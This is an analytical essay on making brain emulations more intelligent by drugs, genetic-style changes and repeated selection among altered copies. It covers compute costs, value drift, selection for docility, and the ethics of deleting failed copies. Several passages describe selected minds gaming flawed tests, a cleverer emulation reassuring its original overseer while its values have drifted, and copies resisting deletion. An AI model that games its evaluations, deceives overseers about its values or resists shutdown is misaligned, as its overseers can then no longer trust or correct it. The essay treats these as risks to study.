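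The drugs did not significantly change how often people found the best answer, which was about half the time. On average, people ended up with slightly less valuable knapsacks, even though they worked harder. On methylphenidate, people spent almost as long on the easiest problems as they did on the hardest ones after the placebo. They also moved items in and out about six times more per problem, and each move added less value. Their first full knapsack had less in common with the best one, which suggests they were choosing less systematically.

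People whose moves were more productive than average on the placebo tended to be less productive than average on each of the drugs, and vice versa. Even methylphenidate and dextroamphetamine, which have similar chemical effects, tended to suit different people. So the owner of an emulation couldn't rely on a setting that works for most people. But an average effect of zero doesn't rule out a useful gain for a particular person. The owner would need to find the best setting only for the few people whose copies do most of the work.

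### Mice with altered genes

The best evidence that a chosen change can improve a healthy brain comes from mice. *Genes and signaling pathways involved in memory enhancement in mutant mice* (Lee, 2014) lists 47 strains with better memory, each with an alteration affecting a particular gene or protein. Most alterations to genes active in the brain make memory worse, and Lee doesn't count the failures. But even if there were a hundred failures for each success, about 1 in 100 changes would help, which is about a hundred times the 1 in 10,000 that would be enough for a large random search.

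The most famous strain dates from 1999, when Tang and colleagues engineered mice to make extra amounts of the protein NR2B in the forebrain. NR2B is part of the NMDA receptor, which helps synapses strengthen. The receptor opens only when a chemical signal arrives at a cell that is already electrically active, so it detects when the two coincide. Receptors containing NR2B stay open longer and let in more calcium, which triggers the strengthening. Animals normally make less NR2B as they grow up, and the extra NR2B partly reversed that decline.

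The altered mice were better at finding a hidden platform in a pool and at remembering where they had received a shock. They also learned more quickly that a place had become safe. In later experiments, the advantage lasted into old age and extended to working memory. Wang, Cui and colleagues made the same change in rats and improved their memory too (*Genetic Enhancement of Memory and Long-Term Potentiation but Not CA1 Long-Term Depression*, 2009).

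Some changes also work in brains that have already grown, which breeding cannot show. Removing the protein Cdk5 from the forebrains of adult mice slowed the breakdown of NR2B and improved their learning. A brief increase in the protein p25 improved memory, although a prolonged increase damaged it. A spur could use the brief increase for an hour and end before the harm appeared.

Many of the improvements have drawbacks that an employer who tested only memory would miss. Mice with extra NR2B respond normally to brief pain but more strongly to lasting inflammation, as *NMDA Receptor Dependent Long-term Potentiation in Chronic Pain* also reports. In some other strains, learned fears fade more slowly. Mice that lack the protein FKBP12 remember a frightening place better, but they have trouble learning where a platform has moved and repeat some actions excessively.

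Researchers also lack a reliable rule for predicting which changes will work. Lasting strengthening of synapses often accompanies better memory but doesn't guarantee it. Of the 38 strains in Lee's list that had been tested for it, 36 showed more strengthening than normal mice, but Lee also lists 13 alterations that increase strengthening without improving memory, and most of these impair memory. *Molecular and Genetic Determinants of the NMDA Receptor for Superior Learning* offers an explanation. Extra NR2B improved memory, while a version with one end of the protein replaced made it worse, although both increased strengthening. The altered version interfered with the weakening of synapses, a process that may clear away connections unrelated to the memory.

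Researchers have also given animals a human gene, ARHGAP11B, that increases the number of cells that produce the neocortex, the brain's large, layered outer sheet. *Human‐specific ARHGAP11B ensures human‐like basal progenitor levels in hominid cerebral organoids* cites an experiment in which mice with the gene had a larger neocortex as adults and did better on tests of cognitive ability. In marmosets, which are small monkeys, the gene enlarged the neocortex and made its normally smooth surface fold, according to *Genetic Mechanisms Underlying Cortical Evolution in Mammals*. These changes took effect while the brain was growing, so they support adding cells to an emulation only if an adult mind can learn to use them.

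These experiments all used fairly simple tasks. A mouse that remembers where a platform is for longer may not reason any better, and a person with an unusually good memory may be no better than others at finding a proof.

### What an emulation would add

An experimenter with an emulation could read the state of every cell, repeat a run exactly, run altered and unaltered copies side by side, and undo any change. *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* lists most of these advantages. They would remove several difficulties that have slowed research on living brains.

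Small gains in intelligence are hard to detect in people, partly because people differ so much. If a change raises a test score by three IQ points, a trial that gives it to half of its participants needs about 800 people to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Unaltered copies of a single emulation would score differently only through luck. If luck shifts a typical score by five points, about 90 copies would be enough, half of them altered. Testing the copies under identical conditions wouldn't remove this luck, because even a slight alteration to an emulation can change the course of a test.

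Practice is another difficulty. Someone who has solved the nine-dot puzzle can't attempt it afresh, so researchers learn little from testing the same person both with and without stimulation. With an emulation, they could start every test from the same saved copy, which had never seen the puzzle. The emulation also needn't know whether anyone had altered it, so its expectations wouldn't affect the score.

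Changes to an emulation could also be much more precise. Tang and colleagues' mice had extra NR2B throughout the forebrain, including regions that process pain. In an emulation, the owner could add it only to the hippocampus, which is important for forming memories, and leave the pain regions alone. Lee suggests that more selective genetic techniques might similarly reduce side effects in animals.

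With scans of many people, the owner could also look for features that the most able people have in common. Comparing 100,000 features across a thousand scans would turn up many correlations with ability by chance, and a real one would need to be at least about 0.16 to stand out. Even then, the feature might not cause the ability. A neuroscientist today would have little way to find out, but the owner could change the feature in a copy and test the copy.

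### Candidate changes

The experiments on animals and people, together with comparisons between species, suggest several changes to try:

| Change | Reason to expect a gain | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Make synapses strengthen more readily | Better memory in mice and rats | Fears may fade more slowly, and relearning may suffer |
| Adjust the balance between exciting and inhibiting signals | Several mouse strains with less inhibition learn better | Too little inhibition can cause seizures |
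| Raise dopamine and similar signals | People make more effort | Able people's effort may become less productive |
| Extend working memory | Reasoning depends on it, and some altered mice have more of it | Gains from training often fail to carry over to other tasks |
| Add branches or contact points to neurons | Human neurons have thicker branches and more contact points than those of other mammals | New contacts might disturb existing memories |
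| Add cells to the neocortex | The human gene ARHGAP11B had this effect in mice that did better on tests | The mice grew up with the extra cells |
| Add links between distant regions | White matter is about half of the human brain but a tenth of a rodent's | Nobody knows which regions to link |

The point about human neurons comes from *Possible roles of deep cortical neurons and oligodendrocytes in the neural basis*, which also describes a human gene that increases the number of contact points and slows the neocortex's maturation. One of Hanson's critics mentioned a similar change, in which some gene variants linked to intelligence seem to make neurons branch more.

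*Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* argues for adding long connections on the grounds that they use a lot of energy, so evolution must have had a good reason to keep so many. The essay's guess is that a major improvement would need over a million new connections. Current implants provide fewer than 10,000, and electrodes tend to kill the neurons around them. In an emulation, adding a connection only means adding an entry to a file, and a long connection need not take more computation than a short one.

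### Searching a few dozen settings

Each of these changes could become one or more settings, such as how readily synapses strengthen in one region. Fisher's geometric model implies that searching over a few settings is far easier than searching over 100 trillion synapses. A single setting can only go up or down, so unless it is already at its best value, a small enough change in one direction will help.

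Settings can also affect one another. An owner with 30 settings could fit a curved surface to the test scores, with a separate term for every pair of settings. That surface has 496 unknown numbers, so the owner would have to test at least 496 combinations. If each combination needed 45 copies to average out luck, the owner would need about 22,000 tests. If each of 100 trillion synapses were a separate setting, the same kind of surface would have about 5 × 10²⁷ unknown numbers.

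Changing a setting also has a larger effect than changing a single synapse. Strengthening one connection among trillions would not measurably affect a test score, but changing a receptor throughout the neocortex might have an obvious effect, because all the affected connections change in a coordinated way.

However, genes already control most of these settings, so the Algernon argument applies fully to them. The largest gains are likely where the trade-offs have changed, as with long links and extra cells, or where a particular person's setting is far from the best one. The other settings may yield little even if they are easy to search.

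### Slow processes, added parts and earlier AI

Neuroscientists know a fair amount about what happens in a neuron within a second but, according to *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, not much about processes that take longer than about five seconds. Learning depends on these slower processes, and so do several of the changes in the table. This is mainly an objection to emulation itself, because an emulation that couldn't learn would be little use as a worker, but it also affects attempts at improvement. A model might reproduce learning accurately at normal receptor levels but be wrong about what happens when those levels double. The owner wouldn't mind this error if the emulation improved anyway, but it would make results from mice a poor guide to which changes to try.

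New neurons added to an adult emulation might contribute nothing, or just add noise. An adult has passed the childhood periods when some abilities develop most easily, and the brain may have permanently lost long connections that it would need. But people can learn to control a robotic arm through electrodes, so adult brains can make some use of new connections. An owner could give an enlarged emulation ten subjective years to adapt, but would have to repeat those years for every design it tested.

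Finally, people who learned what makes emulated brains work better might use that knowledge to build AI that isn't a copy of anyone. The essay on amplification warns that even partial success at emulation could be a major advance towards artificial general intelligence. This forecast matters less now that developers have built very capable AI without such knowledge.

### Starting with bonobos

The first brain that someone tries to improve in this way might not be human. In the blog post *Uploaded Bonobos* (2015), McCluskey considers a world where people can emulate bonobos, but law and public opposition prevent them from emulating humans. Researchers, armies, game companies or financial firms might then have reasons to make the bonobos smarter. He imagines the bonobos reaching human ability within one to ten years through better surroundings, faster hardware and selection among copies with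 small changes. If they did, he sees a 20% or greater chance that they would keep improving at least as fast as later human emulations.

In favour of this, McCluskey argues that bonobo minds seem about as general-purpose as ours. He cites Kanzi, a bonobo who learned to communicate with people, as an example of near-human language ability. That is generous, because Kanzi understood many spoken requests but never used language with anything like a human adult's range. McCluskey's main doubt is that a bonobo's brain is only about a quarter as large as ours, and people with larger brains have slightly higher IQs on average. If size is what limits bonobos, and an adult brain can't make good use of added neurons, the small changes he describes might never be enough.

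Bonobos would be useful test subjects in one respect, because people can already solve problems that bonobos can't. Testers could therefore recognise progress and compare a bonobo's brain with a human brain, which has the missing abilities. If they were trying to improve on an outstanding person, they would have no more intelligent brain to use for comparison.

McCluskey presents all this as a danger, not a plan, and would prefer some humans to be emulated before any bonobo becomes superhuman. He suggests clear laws about who would own an emulated person's labour, to encourage investors to emulate humans sooner. He finds delaying work on apes less attractive, because most ways of doing that would also delay human emulation.

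## How fast selection could run

One of Hanson's critics thought that the right selection pressures could turn emulations into superintelligences "in a weekend". Nobody has an emulation to test this on, but a calculation can show what would have to be true for a weekend to be enough. The answer depends mostly on how much random alterations harm the average copy, how widely the altered copies vary, and how accurately a test can rank them. Nobody has measured any of these for a brain, so the values used here are illustrative guesses. The calculation measures ability in IQ points.

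### One round of selection

Suppose the owner of an emulation makes a million copies of it and alters each at random. The copies' abilities average 2 points below the original's, with a standard deviation of 1 point. About 23,000 of the copies are still better than the original, and the owner can gain about 2.9 points by finding the best one.

The test takes ten subjective hours, and luck shifts a typical score by 5 points. An IQ test has an error of this size if people's scores correlate about 0.89 between one sitting and the next. If the owner keeps the copy with the highest average score, its real ability should differ from the original's by

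zs² / √(s² + e²/k) − L,

where z is 4.86 (the expected highest value among a million draws from a standard normal curve), s is the spread of 1 point, e is the test error of 5 points, k is the number of tests each copy takes, and L is the average loss of 2 points. The results depend heavily on k:

| Tests per copy | Time at 1,000 times human speed | Apparent gain of the top scorer | Real gain |
|---|---|---|---|
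| 1 | 36 seconds | 22.8 | −1.05 |
| 10 | 6 minutes | 7.1 | 0.6 |
| 100 | 1 hour | 3.4 | 2.35 |
| 1,000 | 10 hours | 2.9 | 2.8 |

If each copy takes only one test, luck mostly determines which one scores highest. The winner seems to have gained almost 23 points but is really about a point worse than the original. After fifty rounds of this, the emulation would be about 50 points worse, although each round's winner would seem much better than its source. With six tests per copy, the winner would be slightly better than the original, and with 100 it would be 2.35 points better.

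### Fifty rounds

At 1,000 times human speed, a round with 100 tests per copy takes one hour. Fifty rounds would take just over two days and add about 118 points, which seems to confirm the weekend claim. Running a million copies at that speed takes as much hardware as running a billion emulations at human speed.

But it assumes that the fiftieth round is as productive as the first, with the spread among copies staying at 1 point and the average loss at 2, however far the emulation has moved from the original brain. In Fisher's geometric model, improvements become harder to find as a brain approaches its best state. If each round gained just 5% less than the one before, fifty rounds would add about 43 points instead of 118, and no number of further rounds could bring the total above 47. Even 43 points would be a very large gain for someone who began as an outstanding scientist. It would be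 hard to tell from the first few rounds how quickly the returns diminish, because after five rounds the two totals would differ by only about one point.

### If the changes do more harm

The result also depends heavily on the average loss. If random alterations lowered ability by 5 points on average instead of 2, the winner after 100 tests would be about 0.65 points worse than the original, so the owner would keep the original and progress would stop. Better tests wouldn't help, because there would be only about a one in four chance that any of the million copies was better than its source.

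The owner could then try smaller alterations. When performance varies smoothly, a small change has an effect proportional to its size, which may be good or bad and makes the copies differ. It also has an effect proportional to the square of its size, which is usually bad and lowers the average. Halving the size of the changes halves the spread, to 0.5 points, but cuts the average loss to a quarter of what it was, or 1.25 points. About 6,200 copies would now be better than the original, and the winner after 100 tests would gain about 0.5 points. At that rate, 118 points would take about 250 rounds, or ten and a half days.

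This remedy depends on smoothness, because if halving the changes only halved the loss, to 2.5 points, the winner would still be about 0.8 points worse than the original. Very small changes also make the copies harder to rank, because the differences between them shrink while the test error stays the same. Each time the owner halves the changes, it takes four times as many tests to rank the copies equally well.

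The owner could soon measure these numbers instead of guessing them. Testing a thousand altered copies once each, and the original equally often, would show the average loss to within about a quarter of a point. Measuring the spread is harder, but testing 10,000 copies twice would probably be enough to detect it. If the spread were 1 point, the copies' two scores would correlate at about 0.04, and chance alone would rarely produce a correlation that high in a sample that large. The whole experiment would take about 220,000 subjective hours, or 25 years, which a hundred kilo-ems could finish in about two hours. So Hanson and his critics disagree about something that the first owners of emulations could measure with a fairly small experiment, at least for the first round.

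### Making the tests cheaper

The weekend run is wasteful. Each round takes a billion subjective hours, about 114,000 years, and most of that time goes to copies that had clearly done badly on their first few tests.

Screening the copies in stages avoids most of the waste. Suppose every copy takes five tests, the best 100,000 take another 20, and the best 1,000 of those take another 100. That adds up to 7.1 million tests instead of 100 million. The early stages discard some of the best copies by bad luck, but the final 1,000 get more tests than before, and the expected gain is still about 2.4 points. If the owner reuses the hardware that each stage frees, a round takes about five minutes.

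Starting with fewer copies reduces the computing even further. With a thousand copies and 100 tests each, the winner gains about 0.9 points per round, well over a third as much as with a million copies, using a thousandth of the computing. On hardware that could run a million emulations at human speed, gaining 118 points would take about 131 rounds, or five and a half days instead of a weekend, but the total computing would fall by a factor of nearly 400. If the gains per round were constant, using a million copies would make sense only if finishing a few days sooner were worth that much extra computing.

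All these figures assume that the errors in a copy's tests are independent. A copy that took 100 ten-hour tests in a row would get tired, bored and well practised, so to keep the errors independent, the owner would have to reset it before each test or test 100 duplicates of it at the same time.

Even with resetting, the owner needs many different tests of the same abilities. If every test had the same questions, an alteration might happen to suit those questions, and repeating them wouldn't reveal this. The tests needn't be equally difficult, because an unusually hard test lowers every copy's score and leaves the ranking much the same.

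A reset also erases whatever the copy was learning. If an alteration makes a copy clumsy for a month and then much quicker, selection based on ten-hour tests will reject it.

### Combining changes from many copies

Keeping only the winner also wastes the helpful changes in thousands of other copies. Unlike two people's brains, altered copies of the same scan match synapse by synapse, so the owner can add, subtract and average their alterations.

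Suppose each of the million copies takes only one test, and the owner averages the alterations of the 1,000 top scorers. Luck helped most of them, but their alterations also include helpful changes worth about 0.66 points on average. The harmful changes differ from copy to copy, so they largely cancel out. If performance varies smoothly, averaging 1,000 alterations divides the average loss by 1,000, from 2 points to 0.002. The combined emulation should be about 0.66 points better than the original, whereas the single top scorer would be a point worse.

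Because the remaining loss is so small, the owner could also enlarge the combined change. Making it five times as large would gain about 3.3 points and lose only about 0.05. This beats keeping the best of a million copies after 100 tests, and it uses a hundredth as many tests. It assumes that the effects keep adding up beyond the range covered by the copies, but the owner could check this by building a few versions, with the change enlarged two, five or ten times, and testing each thoroughly.

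The evolution strategies that improve language models work on the same principle. Averaging fails when changes help only in combination. If one copy did well because two of its alterations worked together, averaging would dilute both and lose the benefit. The copies also have to stay close to their common source. Emulations that had worked for months would have grown and lost synapses, so some synapses in one copy would have no counterpart in another.

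In biology, recombination, the mixing of genes from two parents, gives a related advantage. In 1999 the physicist David MacKay compared how much information selection can add to a population's genes with and without it. One bit is enough to choose between two equally likely options. MacKay found that a population gains up to roughly 1 bit per generation if mutation is the only source of variation. With recombination, the gain in bits per generation can be on the order of the square root of the genome's size, which is about 100 bits for 10,000 genes.

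The low figure comes from counting survivors. *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* sets out an older version of the argument, in which two parents have 16 children and two survive. Keeping one child in eight is equivalent to halving the group three times, so selection supplies at most 3 bits. By the same reasoning, an owner who keeps one copy in a million supplies at most 20 bits per round. Fifty rounds would supply at most about 1,000 bits, the equivalent of 125 characters of plain text. The owner would be using little of the information in the test results, but this doesn't set a limit on intelligence, since a short instruction can have a large effect.

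Recombination does better because it can bring together helpful genes that arose in different individuals. Without it, two helpful mutations in separate families compete, and one usually disappears. In *Precision of adaptation*, Watkins also concludes that evolution with recombination can take in information much faster, but only with distributed genetic codes, which spread the information about a trait over many genes.

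MacKay's figure depends on the strong assumption that each gene adds a fixed amount to fitness, whatever the other genes are. Some researchers think this is so unrealistic that the result doesn't apply to any real organism. They defend an earlier estimate of a small fraction of a bit per generation, even with sexual reproduction. Simulations haven't clearly supported a low limit either. An addendum to *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* reports that a simple simulation with sexual reproduction didn't reproduce the limit the essay had described.

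The assumption that the effects of changes add up is more reasonable for emulations, because the owner can choose changes small enough that this is nearly true. The owner can also combine changes from a thousand copies at once, whereas a child has only two parents. But as changes accumulate, they begin to interact, so combining copies would speed up the early rounds of selection more reliably than the later ones.

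### What a test can measure

All these calculations depend on a better score eventually meaning a better mind, which is harder to ensure when the goal is more ambitious. A ten-hour test can measure skill at unfamiliar puzzles, but the critics hope to breed brain researchers, and good research takes months or years. One advocate of evolving emulations accepts that the process would be very slow in subjective time unless someone finds a faster way to judge a mind than having it attempt difficult tasks.

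Suppose the test is a research project lasting one subjective year. At 1,000 times human speed, each project takes almost nine hours. If every copy completes 100 projects one after another, a round takes over five weeks and fifty rounds take five years. Duplicates of each copy could do the projects at the same time, which would cut fifty rounds to about 18 days, but the owner would need enough hardware to run 100 billion emulations at human speed. Either way, each round takes almost 900 times as much computing as the original version. The results might also be less accurate, since a good researcher can easily spend a year on an idea that turns out to be wrong.

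A compromise is to screen the copies with short tests and give research projects only to the finalists. Letting 1,000 finalists do 100 year-long projects each would take about 880 million subjective hours, slightly less than a round of the original weekend. However, the short tests would have to select copies that are also better at research. People who do well on puzzles tend to do well in research, but random changes to a brain may not preserve that relationship, and a copy that had improved only at long projects would rarely reach the final.

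Another difficulty is that no existing test is calibrated far above the best people. Publishers calibrate a test by giving it to a large sample, and even 32,000 people would include only about one with an IQ above 160. Emulations that answered every question correctly would also reach the test's ceiling, and selection could then distinguish them only by speed and luck.

Some tests don't need a human standard. Copies can compete against each other, as chess programs do, and earn ratings that can rise indefinitely. The owner can also set problems whose answers are much easier to check than to find, such as proving a theorem or making a program run faster. These tests would keep selection going well above the human range, but only towards skills that somebody can score. There is no similar way to check a judgement about which question is worth ten years of work, or a plan whose results nobody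 will know for decades.

Selection also favors copies that benefit from any flaw in the test. An alteration might make a copy better at guessing what the examiners want, or more willing to hand in a confident answer that is wrong. Suppose this test-taking skill varies among the altered copies with a standard deviation of 1 point, the same as for real ability. If it affects every test equally, repeating the tests can't average it out. After 100 tests, the winner of a million copies would seem to have gained about 5.3 points, but its real gain would be only about 1.2 points.

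If the spread in test-taking skill were 3 points, the winner's score would rise by about 13.6 points per round while its real ability fell by about half a point. The owner would see about four times as much apparent progress per round as in the original weekend run, even though the emulations were getting steadily less intelligent.

The obvious defence is to select copies with one set of tests and check the winners with another. If scores rise much faster on the first set, the extra gain isn't intelligence. This would catch tricks that work only on particular questions, but not a flaw that all the tests share. For example, if every test had a time limit and a written answer, selection might produce fast, fluent writers rather than more intelligent copies, and they would score well on the second set too. The owner could change the tests from round to round, or judge the copies partly by useful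 work. Either change would make flaws harder to exploit, but would add time or error to each round.

### The cost of computing

Zanichelli and colleagues call the hardware requirements of emulation "radically uncertain". They cite a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom in which estimates for a human brain range from 10^15 to 10^30 operations per second, depending on how much biological detail an emulation needs. According to AI Impacts (2015), the experts at the workshop behind the roadmap considered three levels of detail most plausible, which would require 10^18, 10^22 and 10^25 operations per second.

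For comparison, Zanichelli and colleagues put the theoretical capacity of xAI's Colossus, a cluster that then had 100,000 AI chips, at just over 10^20 low-precision operations per second. The weekend run would need the following number of such clusters:

| What the emulation models | Operations per second, one emulation | Clusters for a million copies per round | Clusters for a thousand copies per round |
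|---|---|---|---|
| Firing neurons and their connections | 10^18 | 10 million | 10,000 |
| Electrical activity within each neuron | 10^22 | 100 billion | 100 million |
| Some of the cells' chemistry as well | 10^25 | 100 trillion | 100 billion |

Companies have built larger clusters since, but none comes close to even the lowest figure in the table.

More efficient software would reduce the computing needed. Most simulations update every neuron and synapse about 10,000 times per simulated second, whether or not anything has happened there. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that updating synapses only when a signal arrives could reduce the computing by several orders of magnitude, although the reduction is smaller in dense networks where many neurons fire at once. But their estimates leave out the long-term changes in synapses that store memories. An emulation without these changes couldn't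 remember the start of a ten-hour test by the end of it, so a useful test subject would need more computing than they estimate.

Memory may be a tighter limit than processing speed. The supercomputer El Capitan can perform about 1.7 × 10^18 operations per second and has 5.4 petabytes of fast memory, enough, by the survey's figures, for two to four human emulations. Machines of this class typically cost about $600 million. Moving data between chips is another bottleneck. Zanichelli and colleagues report that peak processing speed has grown about threefold every two years, while the speed of reading memory has grown only 1.6-fold and the speed of links between chips only 1.4-fold.

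When the weekend run becomes practical depends heavily on these rates. At the lowest of the three levels of detail, running a million copies per round would require a single cluster 10 million times as powerful as the original Colossus. Reaching that power would take about 29 years if processing speed were the limit and about 69 if memory speed were. Reaching enough power for a thousand copies per round would take about 17 or 39 years, respectively. Extrapolating hardware trends over such periods is unreliable, but the gap between the estimates shows that peak processing speed alone is a poor guide to the timing.

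The search looks much more affordable in Hanson's scenario, which begins only when emulations are cheap enough to replace human workers. An hour of an emulation's time must then cost less than an hour of a person's. At $1 an hour, the original weekend run would cost $50 billion. Screening in stages would reduce this to about $3.6 billion, and using a thousand copies per round to about $130 million. A company that expected to copy the winner into millions of jobs could easily justify the cheaper versions, even if it thought they would probably fail. So if emulations are cheap enough to do most of the world's work, selecting among them wouldn't take too much computing unless the tests had to last for years.

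How soon the search could begin depends on which technology arrives last. Hanson notes that emulation needs cheap computers, good scans and good models of cells, and that any of the three could arrive last. If computers do, the first emulation might occupy a whole supercomputer, and people would have years to see large-scale selection coming. If cell models do, plenty of cheap hardware might already exist when the first emulation runs. Hanson expects the transition in that case to be sudden and unanticipated. Someone could then try the weekend run almost immediately, before anybody had much experience of altering emulations safely.

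### A weekend in Hanson's era

The fifty-hour run would take about half a per cent of a calendar year, and Hanson expects the age of emulations to last one or two years. Even if every round took 100 times as long, fifty rounds would take about seven months. Only the slowest version described here, with 100 projects of a year each run one after another, would clearly outlast the era. An owner with enough hardware could run those projects at the same time.

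Hardware would also become plentiful quickly. Hanson expects the economy to double in less than a month, which would make it more than 4,000 times as large after a year. A search that only the richest firm could afford at the start of that year would be affordable for many firms well before the end. The million copies in the original run would be one-millionth of a population of a trillion emulations running at the typical speed of 1,000 times human.

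Competitors would have longer to respond than the calendar time suggests, because everyone else in this economy would be running fast too. To a typical emulation, the fifty hours would last 5.7 years. Competitors would have that time to notice that a firm's new workers were unusually good, hire some of its engineers and begin their own search, so the firm might not keep its lead. Although the weekend's progress would seem explosive to the remaining humans, most emulations would experience it as a fairly long industrial research project.

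## What selection would change besides intelligence

After fifty rounds of selection, the winner would differ from the scanned person in many ways besides intelligence. Selective breeding often has such side effects. For example, guppies bred for larger brains also had smaller guts and fewer offspring. In an emulation, selection could change what the mind wants, whether it stays sane, how readily it obeys, and whether it objects when someone copies or ends it.

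### How untested traits move

Suppose an owner selects for ability as in the weekend run, with a million altered copies taking 100 tests each. The winner's real ability is then about 4.35 standard deviations above the average altered copy's. If alterations that raise ability also slightly tend to reduce kindness, with a correlation of −0.2, the winner's kindness should be 0.2 × 4.35, or about 0.87, standard deviations below the average copy's. Fifty such rounds would lower kindness by about 44 of these standard deviations.

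A trait unrelated to ability would change too, because each winner carries a random alteration that affects every trait. These shifts would partly cancel, but after fifty rounds they would typically add up to about seven standard deviations in either direction.

The problem may be worse for sanity. The average alteration in the weekend run lowers ability by two standard deviations. Selection more than makes up for this loss in ability, but it would not make up for a similar loss in a trait that nobody tests. If sanity fell by as much each round, it would drop by 100 standard deviations in fifty rounds. A mind would presumably become too disturbed to score well long before that, so the tests would preserve some sanity, but only as much as someone needs to get through a ten-hour test.

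Combining the alterations of 1,000 high scorers would avoid most of this accidental damage, but not the loss of kindness in the example, because the high scorers would tend to share that loss. An owner could also test for kindness and sanity, but selection favors copies that score well because of flaws in the tests, and a clever copy could easily work out which answers a kind person would give.

### Whether a more intelligent mind would keep its values

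One of the critics who proposed evolving emulations expected the process to cause a lot of value drift, or unintended change in what a mind wants, because nobody would understand brains well enough to raise intelligence without changing anything else. The critic hoped that the emulations would become clever enough to improve themselves without further drift before their values had changed too much. Long intervals between rounds would help by giving each generation time to make the procedure safer. Alternatively, the owner could stop when the emulations were only somewhat cleverer than people and have them work on designing a safe AI from scratch.

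Either precaution would make a careful owner slower than a careless one. If each generation, running at 1,000 times human speed, spent a subjective year studying the procedure, the run would take about 20 days instead of fifty hours. A rival who skipped the study would finish about 50 subjective years earlier. The critic therefore thought emulation would be safer under heavy regulation or a monopoly.

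Another weakness is that the generation deciding which values to protect would have values that had already drifted. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) suggest a safeguard that suits emulations well, in which earlier saved states of a mind observe the effects of a change and then approve or veto it. The original scan would be the best judge, since a series of versions that each approved the next could drift a long way in small steps. But the original would have to judge a mind cleverer than itself, and that mind might know how to reassure it even if its values had drifted.

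People in the same online discussion disagreed about how much harm a little drift would do. The critic thought an emulation with partly corrupted values would probably produce a future worse than the best possible one but better than extinction, because it would start with human values. Another participant thought outcomes worse than extinction were much more likely, because an altered person might still want other people around and enjoy power or cruelty, but no longer feel compassion.

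The critic replied that the consequences of losing a goal entirely grow as a mind becomes more powerful, but the consequences of giving its goals different weights may shrink, because a powerful mind might be able to satisfy nearly all its goals at once. The other participant thought it ludicrous to apply this to empathy and sadism, and the critic answered that most pairs of goals are not directly opposed. That is probably true, but one opposed pair could be enough for a disaster if the mind were powerful. There is also no assurance that random changes to connections would change only the weights of a mind's goals.

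An emulation's values might be wrong even before selection began. *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* argues that the structures beneath the cortex are especially important to what people value, and that they are more varied physiologically than the cortex. Scientists would therefore need to do substantially more work to model them accurately, and where their knowledge ran out, they would fill in details by seeing what worked. The first successful emulation might reason like the person it was copied from but care about different things. If so, an owner who altered only the cortex to protect the emulation's values would be preserving values that were already wrong.

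### Selecting for obedience

Owners might welcome some changes in character. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing on Econlib (2016), argued that self-interested employers would treat emulations as slaves if neither law nor morality prevented it. They would scan people with docile personalities, make a few dozen copies, and threaten the copies with death to find out how much work they could do. The employers could then demand that much from every other copy.

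Caplan thought that the docility of emulations would make at least 90% of the details in Hanson's book wrong. Hanson replied in *Caplan Audits Age of Em* that docility doesn't matter much for most of the book. In *The Future of Slavery*, he called Caplan's prediction of full slavery "incredible" and treated control over a worker's pain, actions and income as separate property rights. On this account, someone is a slave when other people own all of these rights.

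Caplan was describing a choice among people to scan, which can produce workers only as docile as the most docile capable person alive. Altering brains and keeping the best would remove that limit, as it might for intelligence. This might make emulations more docile even if their owner didn't intend it, because a copy that works hard for ten hours on whatever the examiner sets will probably outscore one that asks what the test is for.

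### Groups that sacrifice their members

Competition might strongly favour emulations that are willing to be deleted. Shulman describes self-sacrificing groups of copies, which he calls superorganisms, whose members would all have this trait. Such a group could save a worker in its most alert state, copy it for each short task and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman estimates that this might multiply productivity severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour. Emulations concerned for their own survival would try to escape the arrangement.

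The same willingness would make selection much easier. Shulman describes altering emulations to mimic the effects of drugs, neurosurgery and genetic changes, and expects most subjects to become impaired or mentally ill. The experimenters would have to delete the failures to free computing power for new attempts, and a group whose members accepted deletion could do this without resistance. It could also profit from its discoveries without relying on patents, because its members would refrain from making unlimited copies of an improved mind.

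In a market where wages barely cover the cost of hardware, even a small advantage could let superorganisms outbid everyone else. A country that banned them might fall behind one that didn't. Shulman also imagines a war in which the side that strikes first destroys its enemy but loses 90% of its own population to retaliation. Ordinary people would consider this a catastrophe, but a superorganism could replace its losses with new copies.

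*Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson's published reply, accepts that copies with shared values can coordinate somewhat better but doubts that this would matter much on a large scale. The parts of a brain share values more fully than members of a family or species do, and members of a team or firm share them more fully than members of a nation do, which suggests that values get harder to keep aligned as groups grow. A mind's values may also be hard to separate from the rest of it, so copies that adapt to different jobs would develop different values. A group that kept restarting from one central version would avoid this but would lose much of what its copies had learned, because there may be no easy way to merge the copies. Hanson adds that evolution has already adapted people to work in loyal teams, and that making them more loyal would probably weaken something else, such as mental agility.

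Hanson also thinks property rights and contracts could achieve most of the gains more cheaply. Before being copied, an emulation could agree that the copy would start with certain resources and end when it could no longer pay for its hardware. Such contracts would favour people who accept these terms peacefully but not require devotion to a group.

Hanson's reply is strongest against the idea of a superorganism that takes over the world. A selection programme needs far less unity than that. A firm would only need a million copies of one person to accept deletion after a few weeks of tests, and Hanson's contracts might achieve that. But altered copies would have to keep a contract that the original signed. If an alteration makes a copy afraid of deletion, the experimenter has to delete it against its will or stop the experiment.

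### The failed copies

The critic who called Hanson's workers disposable was right economically, because an owner can replace a lost copy in moments, but the word leaves out what the copy experiences. In the weekend run, about 977,000 of each round's million copies would be less able than their source. Most of them might not suffer, since few people would notice the loss of two IQ points. Copies in terror, pain or psychosis would be more serious cases, and nobody knows how common they would be. If one alteration in 1,000 had such an effect, fifty rounds would create 50,000 of these minds. The slower version, with 1,000 copies in each of 131 rounds, would create about 131.

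In 1994, Hanson expected that brain models that weren't quite good enough, such as ones that regulated emotions badly, would probably go mad or attempt suicide. Whether they would feel anything is disputed. Chomanski's *Sims and Vulnerability* (2022) cites the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum's argument that consciousness might depend on the particular chemistry of neurons, which an emulation might not reproduce.

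*Ethics of brain emulations* (Sandberg 2014) proposes a principle of analogy for virtual animals, which BioEdge quotes as the advice to "assume that any emulated system could have the same mental properties as the original". Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* quotes Sandberg's example that an experimenter who wouldn't pinch a mouse's tail shouldn't pinch the simulated tail of an emulated mouse either. By the same reasoning, driving an emulated person mad would be about as bad as driving a living person mad. Sandberg told an audience that "we don't want to climb to the heavens on a pile of corpses", according to Inverse's *Brain Emulations Pose Three Massive Moral Questions and a Scarily Practical One*.

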